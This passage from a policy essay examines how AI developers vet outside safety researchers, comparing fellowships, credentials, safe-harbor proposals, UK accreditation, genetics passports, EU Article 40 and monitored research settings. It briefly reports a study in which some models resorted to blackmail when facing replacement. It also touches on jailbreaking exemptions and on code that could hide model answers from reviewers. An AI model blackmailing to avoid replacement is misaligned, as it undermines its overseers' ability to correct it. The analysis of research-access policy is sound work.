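A developer that vouches for the people who study its models also influences what they study. Anthropic's mentors propose the projects, which have to fit the company's research priorities. When it advertised its 2026 cohorts, Anthropic said it was looking for people who would be interested in working there full-time, and that over 40% of earlier fellows had received an offer. A fellow who hopes for one has a reason to avoid a project that would embarrass the company, even if nobody asks them to.

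One project suggests that fellows can still publish unwelcome findings. They tested 16 leading models from several developers, including Anthropic, in a simulated company, and some models resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement. Anthropic lists the project among its examples of the program's work. However, readers can't tell from the published papers which ideas mentors never proposed, and a company's influence would be hardest to see there.

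Fellows also have no formal say in what OpenAI does with their findings. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* reports that their work is generally advisory and that OpenAI gave no details on how it would use the findings in product decisions. This matters more to a researcher who thinks a model is unsafe to release than to one who wants to publish a method.

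Some MATS mentors work at METR, Redwood Research, Apollo Research or the UK AI Security Institute rather than at a developer, so their fellows can study Claude without a supervisor employed by Anthropic. However, these fellows would have no Anthropic colleague to request an exemption for them, which would leave them with less protection for jailbreaking work than fellows supervised by Anthropic staff.

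#### Dependence on contacts

Personal endorsement tends to help people who already know someone. Anthropic's and MATS's shared offices are in Berkeley and London, where a newcomer can meet a future mentor at lunch. Someone in a city with no AI safety group has to approach mentors by email. Open applications and MATS's blind review reduce this advantage, but the employee exemption does not, because only existing collaborators can ask for it.

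Endorsement also depends on the endorser's job. If an Anthropic employee who sponsored a researcher moved to OpenAI in the middle of a project, the researcher would lose their contact at Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't say whether the researcher's account would keep its label. The label would not transfer to OpenAI, where the former sponsor would have no published procedure for vouching for anyone.

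## Credentials held by the individual

An Anthropic employee's endorsement of a researcher counts only at Anthropic, and a host's support usually ends when the researcher leaves. A credential held by the researcher would remain valid if they changed jobs or sought access from another developer. The strictest form is accreditation, in which an outside body makes fixed checks and several providers accept the result. As of May 2026, Hurel and colleagues found no international standard for giving outsiders access to frontier models, and developers were deciding case by case. Parts of an accreditation system already exist in cybersecurity, government statistics, genetics and European platform law.

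### Verified identity and a record of work

The simplest credential is a confirmed identity plus evidence of past work. Individuals get into the lowest cybersecurity tiers roughly this way. The developer's staff check both and turn on access for that one account. Anthropic requires the name on the evidence to match the applicant's. OpenAI also weighs the risk, the intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen the wider cybersecurity field.

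Applicants rejected by Anthropic can reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A bug hunter approved by Anthropic has to apply separately to OpenAI, and Anthropic's approval of a Claude account doesn't cover the same person's separate API account.

This check shows that the applicant is a real person, and the terms bind them personally. The developer takes over supervision. No one reviews the ethics of the research, and the applicant still has few assets if something goes wrong.

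The system works for security researchers largely because their field produces good records. A credit for reporting a software flaw carries a name and a date, and someone other than the applicant has confirmed it. It is also some evidence of good intent, because the finder reported the flaw to people who could fix it instead of selling or exploiting it. A university post is much weaker evidence of intent.

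#### What record would count for alignment research

A good alignment paper is evidence of its author's skill but little evidence of how they handle something dangerous. The ratings below are rough judgments about what a reviewer could learn from different kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it shows | Time a stranger needs to check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper or preprint | Competence | An hour or more | Fake papers are for sale, and AI can write plausible ones |
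| Public code that reproduces a result | Competence | An hour or more | The applicant may have copied it |
| Credited report of a flaw in a model | Competence and restraint | Minutes, if the credit is public | Depends on developers publishing credits |
| Completed grant, confirmed by the funder | Reliability | Minutes | The funder may not know how the researcher used models |
| Reference from a mentor | Competence and conduct | Minutes | Favors people with contacts |
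| Long, clean history on the developer's own platform | Conduct with models | Seconds | Other developers can't see it |

A developer could reasonably ask for a verified identity, one piece of work that others can rerun, and confirmation from a funder or mentor who has dealt with the applicant. Andy Arditi, who listed himself as "Independent" on "Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction", would easily have met that standard after the paper came out. Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins might not have met it before they published their first glitch tokens. Newcomers would therefore need either a lower tier of access where they can build a record or an established researcher who will work with them.

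Flaw reports are the closest equivalent to the security researcher's record. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) suggested that researchers use one platform to register their plans with a developer in advance and log every vulnerability they report. Over time, the platform would hold a dated record of what each researcher planned to test, what they found and whether they reported it properly.

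*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and several of the same co-authors, went further, calling for standard flaw reports, broader disclosure programs that legally protect researchers, and shared infrastructure to pass reports to every affected company. The proposals were meant to get flaws fixed, but a researcher whose reports several companies had accepted could also show that record to a company that had never heard of them.

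### Letting outside bodies choose

Under all of these arrangements, the developer still picks the researchers. Longpre and colleagues objected because they had a strong impression, from informal discussions among themselves and colleagues, that knowing OpenAI employees helped people get into its programs, though they acknowledged that their sample was skewed. According to *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), OpenAI had acknowledged that the outsiders who tested GPT-4 before release were mostly English-speaking academics from the United States, Canada and Britain.

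Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections, and affiliation plays a different part in each.

The legal safe harbor is a promise not to sue people who do research in good faith. Anyone can qualify without prior approval by following the rules: testing only the permitted systems, reporting flaws promptly, keeping the details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days), and leaving other people's data alone. In a dispute, the researcher has to justify what they did, possibly in court, and the company doesn't get the final say on whether they acted in good faith.

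The technical safe harbor is a promise not to suspend researchers' accounts. It is harder to run, because the developer has to tell a researcher from a criminal while both are sending the same prompts. Longpre and colleagues suggested delegating that judgment:

1. The developer gives API keys to trusted universities, government bodies or civil society organizations.
2. Each organization decides which researchers in its own network may use its keys.
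3. The developer can trace all use to the organization's keys, and the organization answers for any misuse.

They compared this to the University of Michigan's role as an intermediary between Meta and outside researchers who studied its users' data.

#### Where unaffiliated researchers stand

Under these steps, a partner could authorize someone it doesn't employ. EleutherAI, one of the partners Longpre and colleagues suggested, grew out of a chat server and could presumably vouch for a solo volunteer it knows. A researcher without such a partner would depend on the alternative they proposed, in which the developer still decides whom to authorize but publishes its criteria, answers applicants within a set time and gives reasons.

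Their appendix, which sketches how a developer would handle a flagged account, is stricter. Researchers register directly with the developer, list their institutional affiliations and prove them with an email address and a website. The developer can suspend a flagged account that never registered. If the account did register, the developer first checks whether it belongs to a recognized academic or research institution. It also checks whether the rule-breaking prompts fit the research plan and whether the researcher has violated the disclosure policy.

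Reid Southen, an artist and the only person on the author list with no institution beside his name, would apparently fail the first check. He and Gary Marcus reported that the image generator Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem", and Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account used for the research without warning or justification. The technical safe harbor is meant to prevent such suspensions, but the version described in the appendix wouldn't clearly cover him.

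Under delegation, the partner would do several of the jobs that affiliation now does for the developer. It would confirm that researchers are real, filter them and share the blame if one misuses a model. It could supervise them only if it looked at how they use its keys. Like a fiscal sponsor that signs a developer's terms, the partner would be answering for people it may barely know, so most partners would probably authorize few strangers.

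#### What developers took up

OpenAI adopted part of the legal proposal after reading an early draft, extending its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". The word "academic" leaves it unclear whether safety researchers without a university affiliation get the same protection.

The National AI Research Resource pilot partly tested the delegation idea. Researchers apply to it through the National Science Foundation, the US government's science funder. Harrington and Vermeulen list the companies' contributions. OpenAI donated up to $1.25 million in credits, including $1 million for safety, evaluations and societal impacts. Microsoft gave $20 million in computing credits, which researchers could also use for OpenAI's models. Anthropic offered access to ten researchers for projects related to climate change and excluded research on Claude itself. The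 companies let a public body run the applications but still decided which subjects to support. The pilot's own rules also excluded independent researchers, because it requires affiliation with a US institution.

Harrington and Vermeulen, who wrote for the consultancy AWO with support from the Mozilla Foundation, wanted an independent body to vet researchers, hand out credits and authorize access to models, data and documents, including before release. They also discussed a milder version proposed by Stanford researchers, in which a review board would read research proposals and send recommendations to the developer, which could still refuse. In 2024 they suspected that governments might have to make access compulsory, since developers had been reluctant to give even the UK's AI safety institute access to unreleased models. Anthropic has since worked closely with the institute.

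Their definition of an external researcher covers anyone outside a developer who works on a not-for-profit basis or for a public interest mission, and it doesn't mention an employer. They also criticized EU law for defining researchers by their organization, because this may leave out people at advocacy groups. But their example of a quick way to identify researchers whose suspended accounts should get a fast appeal was proof of affiliation with a research organization. A fast check is difficult to design without proof of affiliation, unless another body has already done a slow check and recorded the result.

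### Britain's accredited researchers

Britain already has such a slow check for people who want to study data held by public authorities. According to the Office for National Statistics, the Digital Economy Act 2017 lets authorities share this data for research in the public interest, but both the researcher and the research must be accredited.

A researcher without an institution can apply for accredited researcher status in the UK. The UK Statistics Authority's *Accredited Researcher* (2019) tells people applying in a private capacity to write "none" where the form asks for their organization. People who live abroad can also apply, but their projects must take place in a secure environment based in the UK. Full status requires academic qualifications or research experience. Applicants must also sign a declaration and comply with it.

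People without the background for full accreditation can get provisional status under the UK Statistics Authority's *DEA Provisional Accredited Researcher Application Guidance v1.1* (2021) if an accredited researcher has asked them to contribute to a project. They must pass a course in handling data safely and agree to appear on a public list of accredited researchers. According to the ONS, they can upgrade to full status at any time. A similar arrangement would suit newcomers to AI safety, because they could build a track record while working under someone who already has one.

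Researchers who hold the credential must still propose each project through an accredited secure environment before they can access data. Three members of a national panel review the proposal against published criteria. At least one of them is independent, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Accessing Data via the Research Accreditation Framework*. The credential itself lasts for years and covers many projects.

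Accreditation expires, and researchers have to pass an assessment to renew it, whereas AI developers may check an affiliation only once. Anyone who unlawfully discloses personal information obtained through accredited access can also go to prison for up to two years, whether or not they have an employer. A developer can close an independent researcher's account or sue, but it can't impose a comparable penalty.

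#### A credential that some data holders only half accept

Accreditation is useful only where the data holder accepts it as enough. Scotland's Researcher Access Service required applicants to have ONS accreditation from October 30, 2025, according to *researcher approvals and training*. Accreditation takes about three to five weeks. But Scotland also keeps a list of approved institutions. Researchers from other organizations can work with one of these, or with a public support team that runs the analyses for them.

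A solo researcher could therefore write "none" on the form, pass the course, receive the same accreditation as a professor, and still not be able to work with the Scottish data directly. An AI credential could easily be limited in the same way. OpenAI could accept it for free credits but still require affiliation with an organization for GPT-Rosalind.

### Researcher passports in genetics

The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, an international body that sets standards for sharing genetic data, created its Passport standard so that researchers would not have to prove the same facts to one database after another. Each researcher has a digital file that holds several "visas". A visa is a signed electronic statement about one fact, made by an organization in a position to know it. When the researcher asks for data, the database's software reads the visas, checks the signatures and applies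 its own rules. Visas expire, and an issuer can stop renewing them.

The standard defines five types of visa:

- the person's institution and role
- the terms and policies they have accepted
- recognition as a genuine researcher
- permission from a committee to use a particular dataset
- a link between the person's different accounts

A visa can also record who made the statement, such as the researcher, a peer, a computer system, an official with authority to bind the institution, or a data committee. Affiliation is only one of five facts, and a database can check whether a university official confirmed it or the researcher typed it in.

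Credentials held by the individual could replace the single "organization" field on AI developers' forms, which doesn't distinguish between an employer, a host and a $100 membership. An identity service would confirm the applicant's name, a mentor would vouch for twelve weeks of supervised work, a training provider would certify secure handling, and any employer would confirm the job. OpenAI could then ask for proof of identity and a record of work before giving out $1,000 in credits. Anthropic could ask for all four credentials before loosening its filters further, or accept the other three from someone without an employer.

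A passport makes it easier to check facts about a researcher, but each data holder still decides which facts to require. The US National Institutes of Health has built the passport standard into its login service, yet its main archive of sensitive genetic data still requires an institution's official to approve each request. An independent researcher could have a valid passport and find few databases that accept it. A passport can show that someone once took a course, but it can't be used to monitor what they are doing with the data now.

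### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, gives researchers a legal right to access platform data. Article 40 applies to the largest platforms and search engines (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) and covers research on "systemic risks" such as threats to elections or public health. The conditions are stricter for data that only the platform can see than for data that anyone can look up.

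| Condition | Non-public data | Publicly accessible data |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation with a research organization | Required | Not required |
| Independence from commercial interests | Required | Required |
| Disclosure of who funds the research | Required | Required |
| Ability to keep the data secure | Required | Required |
| Access limited to what the research needs | Required | Required |
| Commitment to publish the results free of charge | Required | Not required |
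| Who handles the request | National regulator | The platform |

For non-public data, the researcher applies to a national regulator, which can grant "vetted researcher" status for a specific project. The platform then has to provide the data, and can ask the regulator to change the request only if it doesn't have the data or if sharing it would seriously weaken its security or expose confidential information. The regulator can end access if it finds the researcher no longer meets the conditions, but it has to let the researcher respond first. By contrast, when Harrington and Vermeulen reviewed OpenAI's credit program in 2024, rejected applicants got no reply.

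The required affiliation doesn't have to be with a university. Harrington and Vermeulen describe the EU definition as covering universities, research institutes and other bodies whose main goal is research or research-based education, provided they are not for profit or have a recognized public interest mission. The definition sets no minimum size, so a two-person alignment nonprofit would probably qualify. A researcher working alone on a grant would not.

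For public data, the law extends access to researchers "including those affiliated to not for profit bodies", which implies that others qualify too. A solo grantee who discloses the grant and can protect the data should be eligible. Because researchers send these requests to the platform, the company can make the process slow or difficult, and enforcement comes later. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

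The law may already cover some AI products. In 2024 two nonprofits, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, used Article 40 to ask Microsoft for data, including data on public use of Copilot, its assistant built on GPT-4. Article 40 would cover an AI model only as part of a very large platform, and it provides data about the model's use but not credits, reduced safeguards or access to the model's internals.

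The EU dropped the affiliation condition for researchers requesting material that anyone could see, and kept it where a leak could do real damage. By that standard, OpenAI's affiliation rule for free credits is hard to defend, because the credits pay for a model that anyone in a supported country can buy, but a similar rule for access to a closed model's internals would be justified. Biology models with reduced safeguards are closer to the non-public material, but the EU's definition would still let in more small nonprofits than OpenAI's service agreements do.

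Article 40 also relieves the platform of some blame. If a vetted researcher misuses the data, the platform can point out that a regulator chose the researcher and that the law required it to share the data. A developer that selects its own outside researchers can't defend itself this way.

### Controls on the setting

Developers need to trust a person less when the setting limits the harm that person can do. At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, an AI red-teaming event gave participants access to models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Cohere on secure laptops. According to Harrington and Vermeulen, the access had high rate limits and was technically exempt from the companies' usual moderation. The companies could offer this to people they had not vetted individually because they controlled the machines, the event was temporary, and participants couldn't use the access from home.

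Hurel and colleagues list controls that could do something similar for longer projects:

- **Narrow access:** the researcher's login reaches only the functions that the project needs.
- **Session logs:** someone can review what the researcher asked and what the model answered.
- **Isolated fine-tuning:** the researcher trains a copy of the model in a sealed environment.
- **Time-limited testing:** access for attacks on the safeguards closes on a fixed date.
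- **Rapid reporting:** the researcher tells the developer about a dangerous capability within a set number of hours.

None of these depends on the researcher having an employer. Session logs also let someone else notice misuse, a safeguard that a person working alone can't provide. The reviewer could be the developer, or a university or public institute that runs the environment. Researchers investigating a developer's failings might prefer an outside host, so that the developer doesn't read their prompts for months before they publish.

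#### Running code without touching the model

OpenMined, an organization that builds tools for privacy-preserving research, has proposed letting researchers run experiments without any direct access to the model. As Harrington and Vermeulen describe it, the developer provides a mock version of the system with mock data. The researcher writes the experiment against this version and submits the code. The developer then runs it on the real system, and the researcher downloads the results.

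This would suit an independent researcher who wants to measure how often a model with loosened filters gives dangerous biological advice. The researcher doesn't need to read the advice, because an automated grader inside the environment could score each answer and release only the scores. Whatever their intentions, they would learn, for example, that the model gave a usable answer 12% of the time, but not what any answer was. Secure laptops wouldn't give the same protection, because a person who reads a dangerous recipe on a locked-down screen can still remember it or copy it by hand.

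But with experiments of this kind, researchers can answer only questions they thought of beforehand. Rumbelow and Watkins found their tokens because they noticed strange strings and kept trying things. Someone who receives only a table of scores would probably never see that a model had replied "distribute" when asked to repeat a username. The developer also has to check the submitted code, since a malicious program could encode the model's answers in the scores.

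Harrington and Vermeulen also mention that a developer might offer a slightly different model through a research environment than the one it sells, so people who want to know how the public product behaves should test it through standard access, with its filters in place.

| Job the organization does | Identity and record | Delegated vetting | British accreditation | Genetics passport | Article 40, non-public data | Monitored setting |
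|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | By the developer | By the partner, if it checks | In the secure environment | No | Partly, by the regulator | Yes |
| Contract | Signed by the individual | Partner answers for misuse | Signed declaration, backed by criminal law | Records accepted terms | Legal conditions instead | No |
| Security controls | Mainly login rules | The partner's | In the secure environment | No | Applicant must show them | Yes |
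| Ethics and biosafety review | No | Only if the partner has a committee | Panel reviews each project | No | Regulator reviews the request | No |
| Proof that the applicant is real | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cheap filter | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Protection from blame | Little | Shared with the partner | Yes | Little | Yes | Partly |

The British system serves the most functions because it combines a credential for the person, a review of each project and a controlled place to work. For AI models, a passport or a record of work would need to be paired with a monitored setting to serve as many.

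### The cost of an accrediting body

Someone has to pay for the checks, and in a small field few applicants would share the cost. Suppose an accrediting body for independent safety researchers needs three or four staff and costs $500,000 a year, about as much as 12 average grants from the old Long-Term Future Fund. With 200 applicants a year, each check would cost $2,500, which is more than the usual award of free credits. With 2,000, the cost would fall to $250. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a body for alignment researchers alone makes little sense. It would be cheaper to add AI to an existing accreditation scheme, or to include security and biology researchers from the start.

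A single credential also changes the effect of a wrong decision. The earlier screening example assumed an individual check that passes 90% of honest applicants and 20% of malicious ones. Suppose three developers each offer a model with reduced safeguards, and either run separate checks or all accept one shared credential.

| | Three separate checks | One shared credential |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious applicant gets in somewhere | 49% | 20% |
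| Malicious applicant gets in everywhere | 0.8% | 20% |
| Honest applicant gets in somewhere | 99.9% | 90% |
| Honest applicant gets in everywhere | 73% | 90% |

Someone who wants to attack a hospital needs only one suitable model, so the shared credential is safer on the measure that probably matters most. But the one honest applicant in ten whom the body wrongly rejects is shut out everywhere, even though another developer might have approved them. The separate checks in the table are fully independent, whereas real developers would look at similar documents and make similar mistakes, so the two columns would be closer together.

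Withdrawal has the same effect, because an accreditor that revokes a credential closes every account at once. This helps against criminals but does serious damage to a researcher whose prompts only looked criminal. Longpre and colleagues proposed an impartial reviewer and a deadline of about 30 days for appeals against suspended accounts. An accrediting body would need at least that much protection, and a researcher on a six-month grant would still lose about a month of it waiting for a decision.

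#### Who controls the criteria

Developers are the obvious funders, since they would save on vetting. Harrington and Vermeulen mention an industry-funded body as one option and note that social media companies had agreed to set one up under the EU's disinformation code. But a body that depends on OpenAI and Anthropic for its budget would find it awkward to accredit their harshest critics. Without openly rejecting them, it could define relevant experience so that work the companies like counts for more.

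A government-funded accreditor might have to apply export controls to everyone it approves. In June 2026, for example, US export controls barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. Established safety institutes could run the scheme, but their staff would be judging people who compete with them for grants and would probably know many applicants personally.

Accreditors also tend to prefer evidence that is easy to defend. A degree is easier to defend than a forum post, and a job is easier still, so a scheme created for people without institutional affiliations could come to require one. The appendix to the safe-harbor paper shows how quickly this can happen, even among people who want wider access.

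The British scheme has some protection against this. The law requires the Statistics Authority to publish its conditions for accreditation, and a public consultation by ONS on changing them closed on October 23, 2026. A private accreditor for AI researchers would have no duty to publish its conditions unless its founders wrote one into its rules, so independent researchers would have to ask for it before its scheme began.
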